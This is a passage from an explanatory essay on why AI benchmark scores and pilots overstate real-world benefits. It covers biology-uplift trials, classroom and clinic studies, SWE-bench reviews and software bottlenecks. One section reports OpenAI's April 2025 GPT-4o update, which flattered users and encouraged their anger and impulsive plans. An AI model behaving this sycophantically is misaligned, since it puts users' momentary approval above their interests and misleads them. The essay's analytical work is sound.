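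Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The paper reports that participants with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is probably a ratio of odds, not of percentages, because the largest gain on any single benchmark was only about fourfold. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison. But the models alone often scored higher than novices using them, as in the medical trial.

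The second team, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), moved the test into a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups for eight weeks. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together represent the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

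| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

In the first result, four people in the group with AI finished, compared with five in the other group. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have had the higher rate. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible both with AI reducing the chance of success by about three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

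AI seems to have helped people get further into the work. Those who had it were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%, but the interval includes no effect and some harm.

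The participants' conversations with the models help explain why the gain was smaller than in on-screen tests. The models could give usable instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, possibly because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better, and 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

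The trial cannot rule out a substantial benefit, even from the models it tested. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With more time, AI users might have turned their lead in the early steps into finished work.

The researchers also warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. Later models, more practised users or laboratory automation could increase the benefit. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so it left out difficulties that a real novice would face. A regulator can use the result as evidence that models with high benchmark scores did not give novices a large, reliable advantage in the laboratory in 2025, but it does not show that AI gives them no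 help.

### Surrogate outcomes

Medical outcomes and laboratory work take time to measure, so evaluators often use a surrogate outcome, a quick or cheap measure that stands in for the one that matters. A surrogate can predict the outcome well for years and then fail when a new tool changes how people achieve it. The problem is easier to see if the change in the outcome is split in two:

change in outcome = a × change in surrogate + effect through other routes

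Here a is how much the outcome has usually risen for each one-unit rise in the surrogate. Suppose pupils who solve ten more practice problems have usually scored five points higher in the exam, so that a = 0.5. A new AI tool helps pupils solve 20 more problems, and the school forecasts a gain of 10 points. But the pupils copy the answers, and the lost effort takes 15 points off the forecast gain, so their exam scores fall by 5 even though the school measured the practice problems correctly. The old relation held because solving a problem used to require thinking about it. The school could discover the mistake only by measuring exam scores too.

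Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected more than two dozen cases from education, health care, software and law in which AI systems scored well but did not bring the expected benefit. Because they were looking for such failures, their collection cannot show how common the problem is. They propose measuring what people can do with the AI and, separately, what they can do without it afterwards. One can improve while the other worsens, and which one matters depends on whether people will have the AI when they need the skill.

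### Practice scores and a later test

The invented school has a close counterpart in a trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes its design. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers and included guidance from teachers. Afterwards, all the students took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results, here relative to the group with textbooks:

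| | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | No difference |

A school that judged the tools by practice scores would have adopted either one, but GPT Base lowered test scores and GPT Tutor did not raise them. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, conclude that students used GPT Base, the unrestricted version, as a "crutch" during practice. The hints in GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm, but its practice scores were an even worse guide to learning, because students improved most in practice with it and still did no better on the test.

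The trial tested one subject at one school with a model from 2023, and it could not measure skill loss over months of use. A better model might not have changed the result. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, although GPT-4 scores higher than GPT-3.5 on reasoning benchmarks. The coursework may rarely have needed the extra ability, or the comparison may have been too imprecise to detect a small difference.

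### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Surrogates can mislead even when the test runs in the real product with real users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also encouraged users' anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

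Before the release, OpenAI had run its usual benchmarks and safety checks, and the results generally looked good. It had also given the update to a small share of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The company judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two answers users prefer, and by how much they use the product. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users' reactions.

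A thumbs-up records whether an answer pleases someone at the time. Suppose a man who is furious with his manager asks a chatbot for help with a resignation letter. He may give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises his courage, but not to one that suggests waiting until morning. If he regrets the letter a week later, the first answer will still score higher in an A/B test based on these ratings.

OpenAI had also used the same kind of rating to train the update. It added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses to the signals that reward a model for good answers, and it believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test was therefore a poor check on the training, because both depended partly on what users liked immediately. In its first statement, posted on its user forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused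 too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

The release began on 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company has published no figures from the A/B test, and it called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. The test may have predicted users' immediate reactions quite accurately, so a larger test would probably have led to the same decision. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release and may block a launch over a model's behaviour, even if the A/B results are good.

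### Code that passes the tests

Programming benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified use automatic tests as a proxy for whether code is useful. In a real project, the people responsible for the code, called maintainers, read each proposed change and decide whether to accept it.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares passing the benchmark's tests with being accepted by a project's maintainers. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest from late 2025, and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written fixes, which shows how much such judgments vary.

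METR used the 68% to adjust the models' results. Suppose a model's repairs pass the tests for 50 of 100 problems, and maintainers accept 17 of them. The adjusted acceptance rate is 17%/0.68 = 25%, half the benchmark score of 50%. In METR's actual results, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests after this adjustment, and the models' average acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their average benchmark score.

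Some of the rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or failed to solve the problem. The acceptance rate, the score that matters to a maintainer, could also miss improvements in quality. Claude 4 Opus had hardly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only a matter of style.

METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from the maintainer and tries again. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which lowered the standard for the AI changes.

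Automatic tests can also be too strict, because programmers often write them to check one particular repair, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every repair that failed the tests. In a small check of 27 problems, it found a valid repair among the failures for only one, and correcting for this made little difference. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found faulty tests far more often, but only among hard problems.

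In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the step-by-step records of AI agents on a benchmark that simulates airline customer service. They found that mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the benchmark to understate the leading agents' reliability by nearly 50%. They also found failures that the scores did not reflect and that would probably have caused serious trouble with real customers.

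## Delivery by ordinary organisations

During a pilot, the supplier's staff often train the users, fix faults within days and call anyone who stops using the tool. Once the tool goes on general sale, this work passes to managers with many other duties. The benefit can then shrink even if the users, their requests and the software all stay the same.

Implementation fidelity is how closely the delivered intervention matches the one that researchers studied. The core of an intervention is the parts that produce its effect, and an organisation can change the other parts without harm. Often nobody knows whether a part belongs to the core until someone changes it.

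Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of likely mistakes. While building it, Penda learned that the timing of the warning was a core part of the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often already explained the treatment and found it awkward to take it back.

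Penda also made local changes that improved the tool. Early versions gave too many serious warnings about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made the tool more lenient about these gaps. It also added Kenyan treatment guidelines and stopped the tool from asking for tests that Penda's clinics could not do. Some of these choices would probably be wrong for a hospital in another country that copied the software exactly.

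Training, supervision and incentives are harder to copy than software. They can also weaken while the written description of the programme stays the same, as happened in Kenya's schools.

### One teaching contract, two organisations

In 2009 the Kenyan government announced a plan to hire contract teachers, who work for a fixed term at low pay and in principle keep their jobs only if they teach well. Earlier trials in Kenya and India had found that pupils learned more when schools hired such teachers. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the government could achieve the same result as a charity.

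The experiment ran from June 2010 to October 2011 in 192 government primary schools across all eight of Kenya's provinces. The researchers sorted the schools into groups of three similar schools and drew lots within each group. One school got no extra teacher, another got a contract teacher through a Ministry of Education programme, and the third got one through a programme run by the Kenyan branch of World Vision, an international charity. Teachers in both programmes needed the same certificate and had the same contract terms, and the same team tested all the pupils over the same dates.

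A government programme usually starts later than the charity's pilot, in other districts and with other pupils, so a difference in results may not be due to who ran it. Here, schools were assigned at random to one organisation or the other, so any difference in results between the two programmes must come from the organisation that ran them or from chance. Random assignment does not identify which feature of the organisation made the difference.

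The table gives the effect on English and mathematics scores, in standard deviations, compared with schools that had no contract teacher:

| Analysis | World Vision | Government | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for the school's earlier scores | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Change over time within each school | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| No adjustment | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

An effect of 0.18 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. When the government ran the programme, the adjusted effect was close to zero.

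The gap almost disappears without the adjustment for starting scores. Before the programme began, pupils in the government's group already scored 0.14 standard deviations above the schools without a contract teacher, while World Vision's pupils scored only 0.04 above them. The government group's lead was 0.12 at the end, so it had not grown. Bold and colleagues found no sign of tampering with the draw or of serious faults in the tests, and they attribute the uneven start to chance. If they are right, the adjusted figures are better. Even so, the gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only in the analysis of changes within schools.

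The government did manage to place teachers. In both programmes, nearly nine in ten schools hired someone at some point, and nearly all of those teachers taught the intended classes for at least part of the time. The government's teachers were also somewhat better educated. The larger differences appeared after hiring:

| | World Vision | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay in pay | 2.1 months | 3.0 months |
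| Schools that had a monitoring visit | 96% | 85% |
| Teachers present when researchers visited | 73% | 63% |
| Teacher turnover | 45% | 71% |
| Teachers who felt the union represented them | 15% | 38% |

The gap in attendance could be due to chance, but the other four are statistically significant. Each extra month of delay in pay was associated with gains in test scores that were 0.057 standard deviations smaller, so the government's longer delays could account for between a quarter and a third of the gap in test scores.

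Politics probably mattered more. In October 2010, four months into the experiment and long before it had any results, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union sued and organised protests that ended in a national strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to give all 18,000 permanent jobs. The agreement did not cover the teachers in the experiment, but those in the government's programme had reason to hope for the same treatment. A fixed-term contract gives people little reason to work harder if they expect to stay whatever they do, so the incentive was weaker in the government's programme even though both programmes used the same contract wording.

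Bold and colleagues estimate that the political backlash explains about half of the gap, because the gap was roughly half as large where the government's teachers had no observed contact with the union or with the 18,000 new recruits. But this contact was not randomly assigned, and schools with union visits may have differed in other ways.

Reweighting participants to match the eventual users would not have predicted this loss. *Scaling Up What Works* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2013), an earlier version of the study, compared effects across regions and found no reason to doubt the previous trials on grounds of geography. The pupils were similar enough, but a different organisation ran the programme. Kenya may not be an isolated case, because the economist Eva Vivalt compared evaluations of many programmes and found smaller effects in those run by governments.

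The experiment also tested different versions of the contract. In both programmes, the best version combined higher pay with training for the parents and teachers on each school's management committee, who supervised the new teacher. World Vision's largest gain, 0.81 standard deviations, came when schools did the hiring, while the government's largest, 0.53, came when officials hired centrally. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary by a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, suggests that the charity could rely on local oversight while the government's larger bureaucracy needed central control. Each gain is the best of eight versions and comes from only four schools, so the winner's curse has probably inflated both.

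The national programme left out the committee training. In the government's part of the experiment, schools with the most similar version scored lower than schools without a contract teacher, though not significantly. Bold and colleagues had no test scores for the pupils of the 18,000 national recruits, so the effect of the national deployment itself is unknown. They also warn against concluding that governments always deliver worse than charities, and cite Kenya's national deworming campaign as a successful government programme, though deworming tablets work whether or not anyone believes in an employment contract.

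### Smaller classes on paper and in practice

A programme can also fail because its participants barely receive it. In the late 1980s, Tennessee's STAR experiment randomly assigned young pupils to classes of 13 to 17 or classes of 22 to 25, and those in the small classes scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. The state then gave some of its poorest districts money for smaller classes through Project Challenge, but the average class there shrank only from 26 pupils to 25.

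The small classes in STAR had seven or eight fewer pupils than the ordinary ones. If each pupil removed from a class raises scores by the same amount, removing one would raise them by only about 0.03 standard deviations. A disappointing result in the Project Challenge districts would therefore be weak evidence on whether small classes work, because the pupils there hardly had them.

In the 1990s, California paid schools to reduce class sizes, and classes became much smaller. But schools ran short of experienced teachers, which reduced the benefit of the smaller classes.

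These two problems call for different checks. An official could have found Tennessee's problem by counting the pupils in each class. In California, class sizes would have looked excellent, so the official would also have had to check who was teaching. A pilot in a few schools could not have revealed the shortage, because a few schools can find good teachers without using up the supply. Similarly, a company that tests an AI tool in one office may rely on its two or three best trainers, who could not train staff in fifty offices at the same time.

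### Judges and risk scores in Kentucky

People can also change how they use a tool after its launch. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The score was a statistical estimate of the chance that the defendant would miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges could disagree with it.

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined the results in more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail after the law took effect, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly. Much of the change wore off over time as judges returned to their old habits.

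A test of the score's accuracy could not have predicted that the score would have less effect once judges stopped following it. A pilot lasting a few months would have recorded the judges' early behaviour and overstated the lasting effect.

### Coaching clinicians at Penda Health

AI Consult also leaves the decision to the clinician. Penda studied what happened when managers actively encouraged its use. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who see patients on their own after three years of study and a supervised year. The tool, which runs on GPT-4o, checks their notes at several points during a visit. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red warning appears in a pop-up window, and the officer must acknowledge it but need not follow it. In an earlier version, officers had to ask for advice, and they did so in only about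 60% of visits.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half it ran silently, so Penda could count the warnings they would have seen. During the first month, officers had initial training but no further encouragement. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in each group ended with an unresolved red warning, so officers with the tool were often missing or ignoring its most serious advice.

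In March, Penda began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Respected peers at each clinic coached the officers, managers contacted those who rarely acted on warnings, and each officer could see their ranking against others. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

Independent physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The table shows how much less often its users made each kind of error:

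| Kind of error | First month | With active support |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the first month, the confidence intervals for diagnosis and treatment included no effect. With active support, all four reductions were statistically significant.

Korom and colleagues see this as evidence for active support, but other things changed in the same weeks. Many officers had been getting warnings late because the system slowed down under heavy use, and Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. They also improved the instructions to the model, and the officers gained practice. Penda did not randomise the coaching, so nobody can tell how much it contributed. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap for every kind of error, and the reduction in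 testing errors was slightly smaller in the second period.

The physicians also judged the written record, and the tool encouraged officers to write more, so some of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the care. When Penda called patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those seen by officers with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about four in ten patients answered. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

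*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and analysed outcomes for 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

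After adjustment for clinic and officer, the estimate reversed to favour the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77. The reversal probably occurred because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic, for instance, had 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. The confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes the value for no effect (1). In absolute terms, the tool could prevent up to 13 treatment failures per 1,000 patients or cause one more, with a central estimate of five fewer. Five fewer would be a worthwhile gain when about 20 patients in 1,000 have a treatment failure, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

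Reviewers again found better notes in the AI group, with about 1.7 times the odds of an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, puts this finding in its headline, although the trial's main outcome was treatment failure. The trial found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use among patients with a fever, or in the treatment of high blood pressure.

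Part of the warnings' potential benefit was lost because officers often did not follow them fully. Experts examined 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in only 28% of cases.

The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it is a better guide to what a clinic would gain from simply installing it than the earlier study was. It does not measure how much the coaching had helped, because it used a different main outcome and gave no group of officers extra coaching. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in a network that had just spent seven weeks promoting the tool. The benefit might be smaller in other clinics, because few have Penda's digital systems and experience, or larger, because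 Penda already audits its clinicians' work and other clinics may have more mistakes to prevent.

Some benefits would not show up in a 14-day outcome. An officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A trial would need far more patients to measure how often such cases happen. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

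The cost of delivery also depends on the support. Running the model cost about 4 US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower in the AI group. The 4-cent figure excludes other costs of ownership, and a clinic repeating Penda's active deployment would also have to pay for the coaches' time.

### The claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail

Zava (2026), in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*, could not reconstruct the figure that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. Many managers have heard this figure, which would make poor delivery look almost inevitable. It comes from *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*, a report that Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in July 2025 without peer review.

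According to Zava, a business blogger, the report draws on 52 interviews with executives and 153 survey responses from four industry conferences, although other accounts give different sample sizes. It measured outcomes about six months after the pilots. Zava found two separate claims in it, that only about 5% of custom AI tools for companies reached regular use and that about 95% of organisations saw no measurable return. Headlines merged these into a failure rate for pilots.

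The difference matters because a failure rate depends on its denominator. Suppose 100 companies consider a custom tool, 25 pilot it and 5 adopt it. Then 95% of the companies did not adopt the tool, but 20% of the pilots led to adoption. A pilot that ends without adoption may even have been useful, if it kept the company from buying a tool that didn't work.

A lack of measurable return is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a tool may save staff time that does not appear in the accounts within six months, or the company may never have measured the return. Nobody can calculate a treatment effect from such answers, good or bad, without data from similar companies that had no AI.

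The sample cannot support a precise rate for companies in general either. If the 5% came from the 52 interviews, it would represent two or three organisations. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 16%. This sample was not random, and the NANDA report warns that organisations willing to discuss their difficulties may differ from those that declined.

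Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, could not find how the report arrived at 95% and asked its writers to publish the data or retract the claim. Zava adds that Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents and that the report's recommendations point towards its products. In an October 2025 survey with links to Wharton, about three in four business leaders reported positive returns from AI. That figure is also self-reported, and it uses a looser definition of success.

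To estimate a credible failure rate, researchers would have to list the pilots and define failure before anyone knew the results, and allow enough time for the tools to come into ordinary use.

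## Bottlenecks after the task that AI speeds up

Staff may use an AI tool as intended and finish their task much faster, yet their organisation may produce hardly any more. Most products need several kinds of work, and speeding up one adds little if the others take as long as before. Trials usually measure the task the tool helps with, so they can measure that task accurately and still predict final output poorly.

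### Time shares and spare capacity

Suppose a software team spends 30% of its time writing code and 70% planning, reviewing, testing and releasing it. If an AI tool halves the time for writing code, its supplier could truthfully advertise that it doubles coding speed, but the team saves only 15% of its total time. Even a tool that wrote all the code instantly would save only 30%. If the team spends the saved 15% on more work of the same mix, it produces about 18% more, because 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18.

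The 18% depends on people moving between tasks. In many companies, reviewers can check only a limited number of changes, whatever the programmers do. Suppose 100 developers each propose ten changes a month, and the company's reviewers can check 1,100 a month. In a pilot, ten developers get an AI tool and propose 20 changes each. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,100, the reviewers check everything, and the pilot correctly shows that the tool doubles its users' output. When all 100 developers have the tool, they propose 2,000 changes a month, but the reviewers still check only 1,100. The company's output of reviewed changes rises by only 10%, because the reviewers had time for only 100 more changes a month.

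### A production function with a weak link

Economists describe such limits with a production function, a formula for how much output a producer gets from its inputs. A common version has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

output = [a × code^ρ + (1 − a) × review^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here "review" means all the human work that follows writing code. Both inputs and the output equal 1 before the AI tool arrives. At that point, 1% more code raises output by about a × 1%, where a is the weight on code.

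The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising producer changes the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 0.25 and code becomes 1% cheaper relative to review, the team will use only about 0.25% more code for each hour of review. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

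Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software, which makes ρ = −3. Suppose code and review have equal weights (a = 0.5), and AI raises the amount of code 2.8 times while review stays the same. Then output is (0.5 × 2.8⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 1.24, a gain of 24%. As the amount of code grows further, the first term shrinks towards zero and output approaches 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26, so the gain cannot exceed about 26%. Economists call this a weak-link model because the input that does not improve limits total output.

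The equal weights are only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Elasticity (σ) | Weight on code (a) | Gain from 2.8 times as much code | Gain from unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 24% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 52% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 47% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 60% | 700% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 67% | No limit |

### From lines of code to released software

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which of three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, from early 2025, write and edit code while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents, from May 2025, take on a whole task and return the finished changes.

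The researchers used a matched event study, which compares people before and after an event with similar people who did not experience it. They paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool and had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because many apparent non-users in 2025 may have been using AI privately. The table shows the effect 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

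| Weekly activity | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | about +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No estimate | about +30% |

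A commit is a set of related changes that a developer saves with a short description. A pull request asks colleagues to review changes and add them to the project, and a release is a version packaged for users. The cumulative increase in commits was about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added, and 180% with all three generations. A forecast of software output based on commits would have been about six times too high.

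The last column adds up separate estimates, although the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. The total for releases excludes autonomous agents because they could not publish releases.

Each figure is also an average of individual developers' percentage increases. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined total rises by only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, so a company with busy programmers should expect a smaller increase than the average.

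### How well the weak-link model fits

To estimate the elasticity, Demirer and colleagues treated each row of the table as a stage that combines the output of the previous row with human effort. They used only the autocomplete figures, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. The best fit had an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage. With these values, the formula turns 228% more code into 54% more files, 30% more commits, 19% more pull requests, 13% more projects and 9% more releases. The measured increases were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%.

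In the fitted model, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.5% if nobody put more effort into the later stages. The measured gain with interactive agents was about twice that. Either these agents also help with later stages, as the researchers believe, or developers moved some of their saved time to those stages, which the model leaves out.

The model's good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Demirer and colleagues chose two numbers to match five data points and assumed that every stage works alike. They acknowledge that the model is highly stylised. Lines of code may also overstate the work done, since AI often writes longer code than a person would. They reply that with autocomplete the developer approves each suggestion, but a developer may well approve code that is longer than necessary. The drop in gains from commits to releases does not depend on line counts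 or on the model.

### Limits of the comparison with non-adopters

Developers were not assigned the tools at random, and a developer may adopt one just before a busy period that would have happened anyway. To gauge this bias, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid version of the website, had a burst of activity that soon faded to no clear effect. Adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, still made 23% more commits months later. Docker may itself increase output, so 23% is a high estimate of the bias. It is well below the 109% for interactive agents but about as large as the 20% gain in releases. When the researchers ran the same test on releases, they found smaller effects for the two products than for AI.

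Demirer and colleagues checked only their autocomplete estimate against randomised trials of the same kind of tool. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined trials at three companies with 4,867 developers and found that developers with the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The autocomplete estimate of a 36% increase in commits is compatible with that result, although commits and completed tasks are different measures. These trials cannot confirm the much larger estimates for agents. Demirer and colleagues also cite METR's first randomised trial as evidence on agents, but that trial found a slowdown.

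Because adopters and their matches are a year apart, anything else that raised activity during 2025 but not during 2024 would also look like an effect of AI. The release figures come from fewer people, because the researchers could calculate a percentage change only for developers who had published a release shortly before adoption, and only about a quarter of the autocomplete adopters had. Some of the gap between commits and releases could therefore reflect different developers, although the researchers found the same pattern at different levels of activity.

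Demirer and Musolff, two of the three researchers, once held postdoctoral positions at Microsoft and are now its paid research consultants, according to a disclosure published by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The bureau circulated the paper without peer review. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells one of the tools, so it benefits from a finding of large effects on coding but not from one of small effects on releases. The direction of any bias is therefore unclear. Outsiders cannot check the usage data because it is confidential.

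### More new apps without more use

Released software is useful only if people use it, so Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. New apps on Google's Android store, after a long decline to 42,000 a month in January 2025, recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

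Total use of the new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the marketplaces. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or good apps may struggle to get noticed among so many others. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and three months is a short time for an app to gain users.

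Some users could be switching to apps that suit them better without using more apps in total. The researchers also argue that the growing share of unnoticed apps rules this out, but the number of apps that do get noticed could still be growing. If the number of new iPhone apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the unnoticed share rose from 79% to 86%, the number with at least ten ratings would rise from 8,400 to 11,200.

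### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one company's response to a review bottleneck. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the product). The researchers had records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

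| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests reached 2.09 times their earlier level in the tenth month. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed stable. They found little sign that developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

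Human reviewers could not keep up, because pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the company handed much of the checking to software. The share of changes that were reversed stayed stable, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reversals per developer still rose about 1.4 times. Bug fixes grew faster than other work, and the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code. They had no data on outages, sales or customers, so the doubling applies to a middle stage of production.

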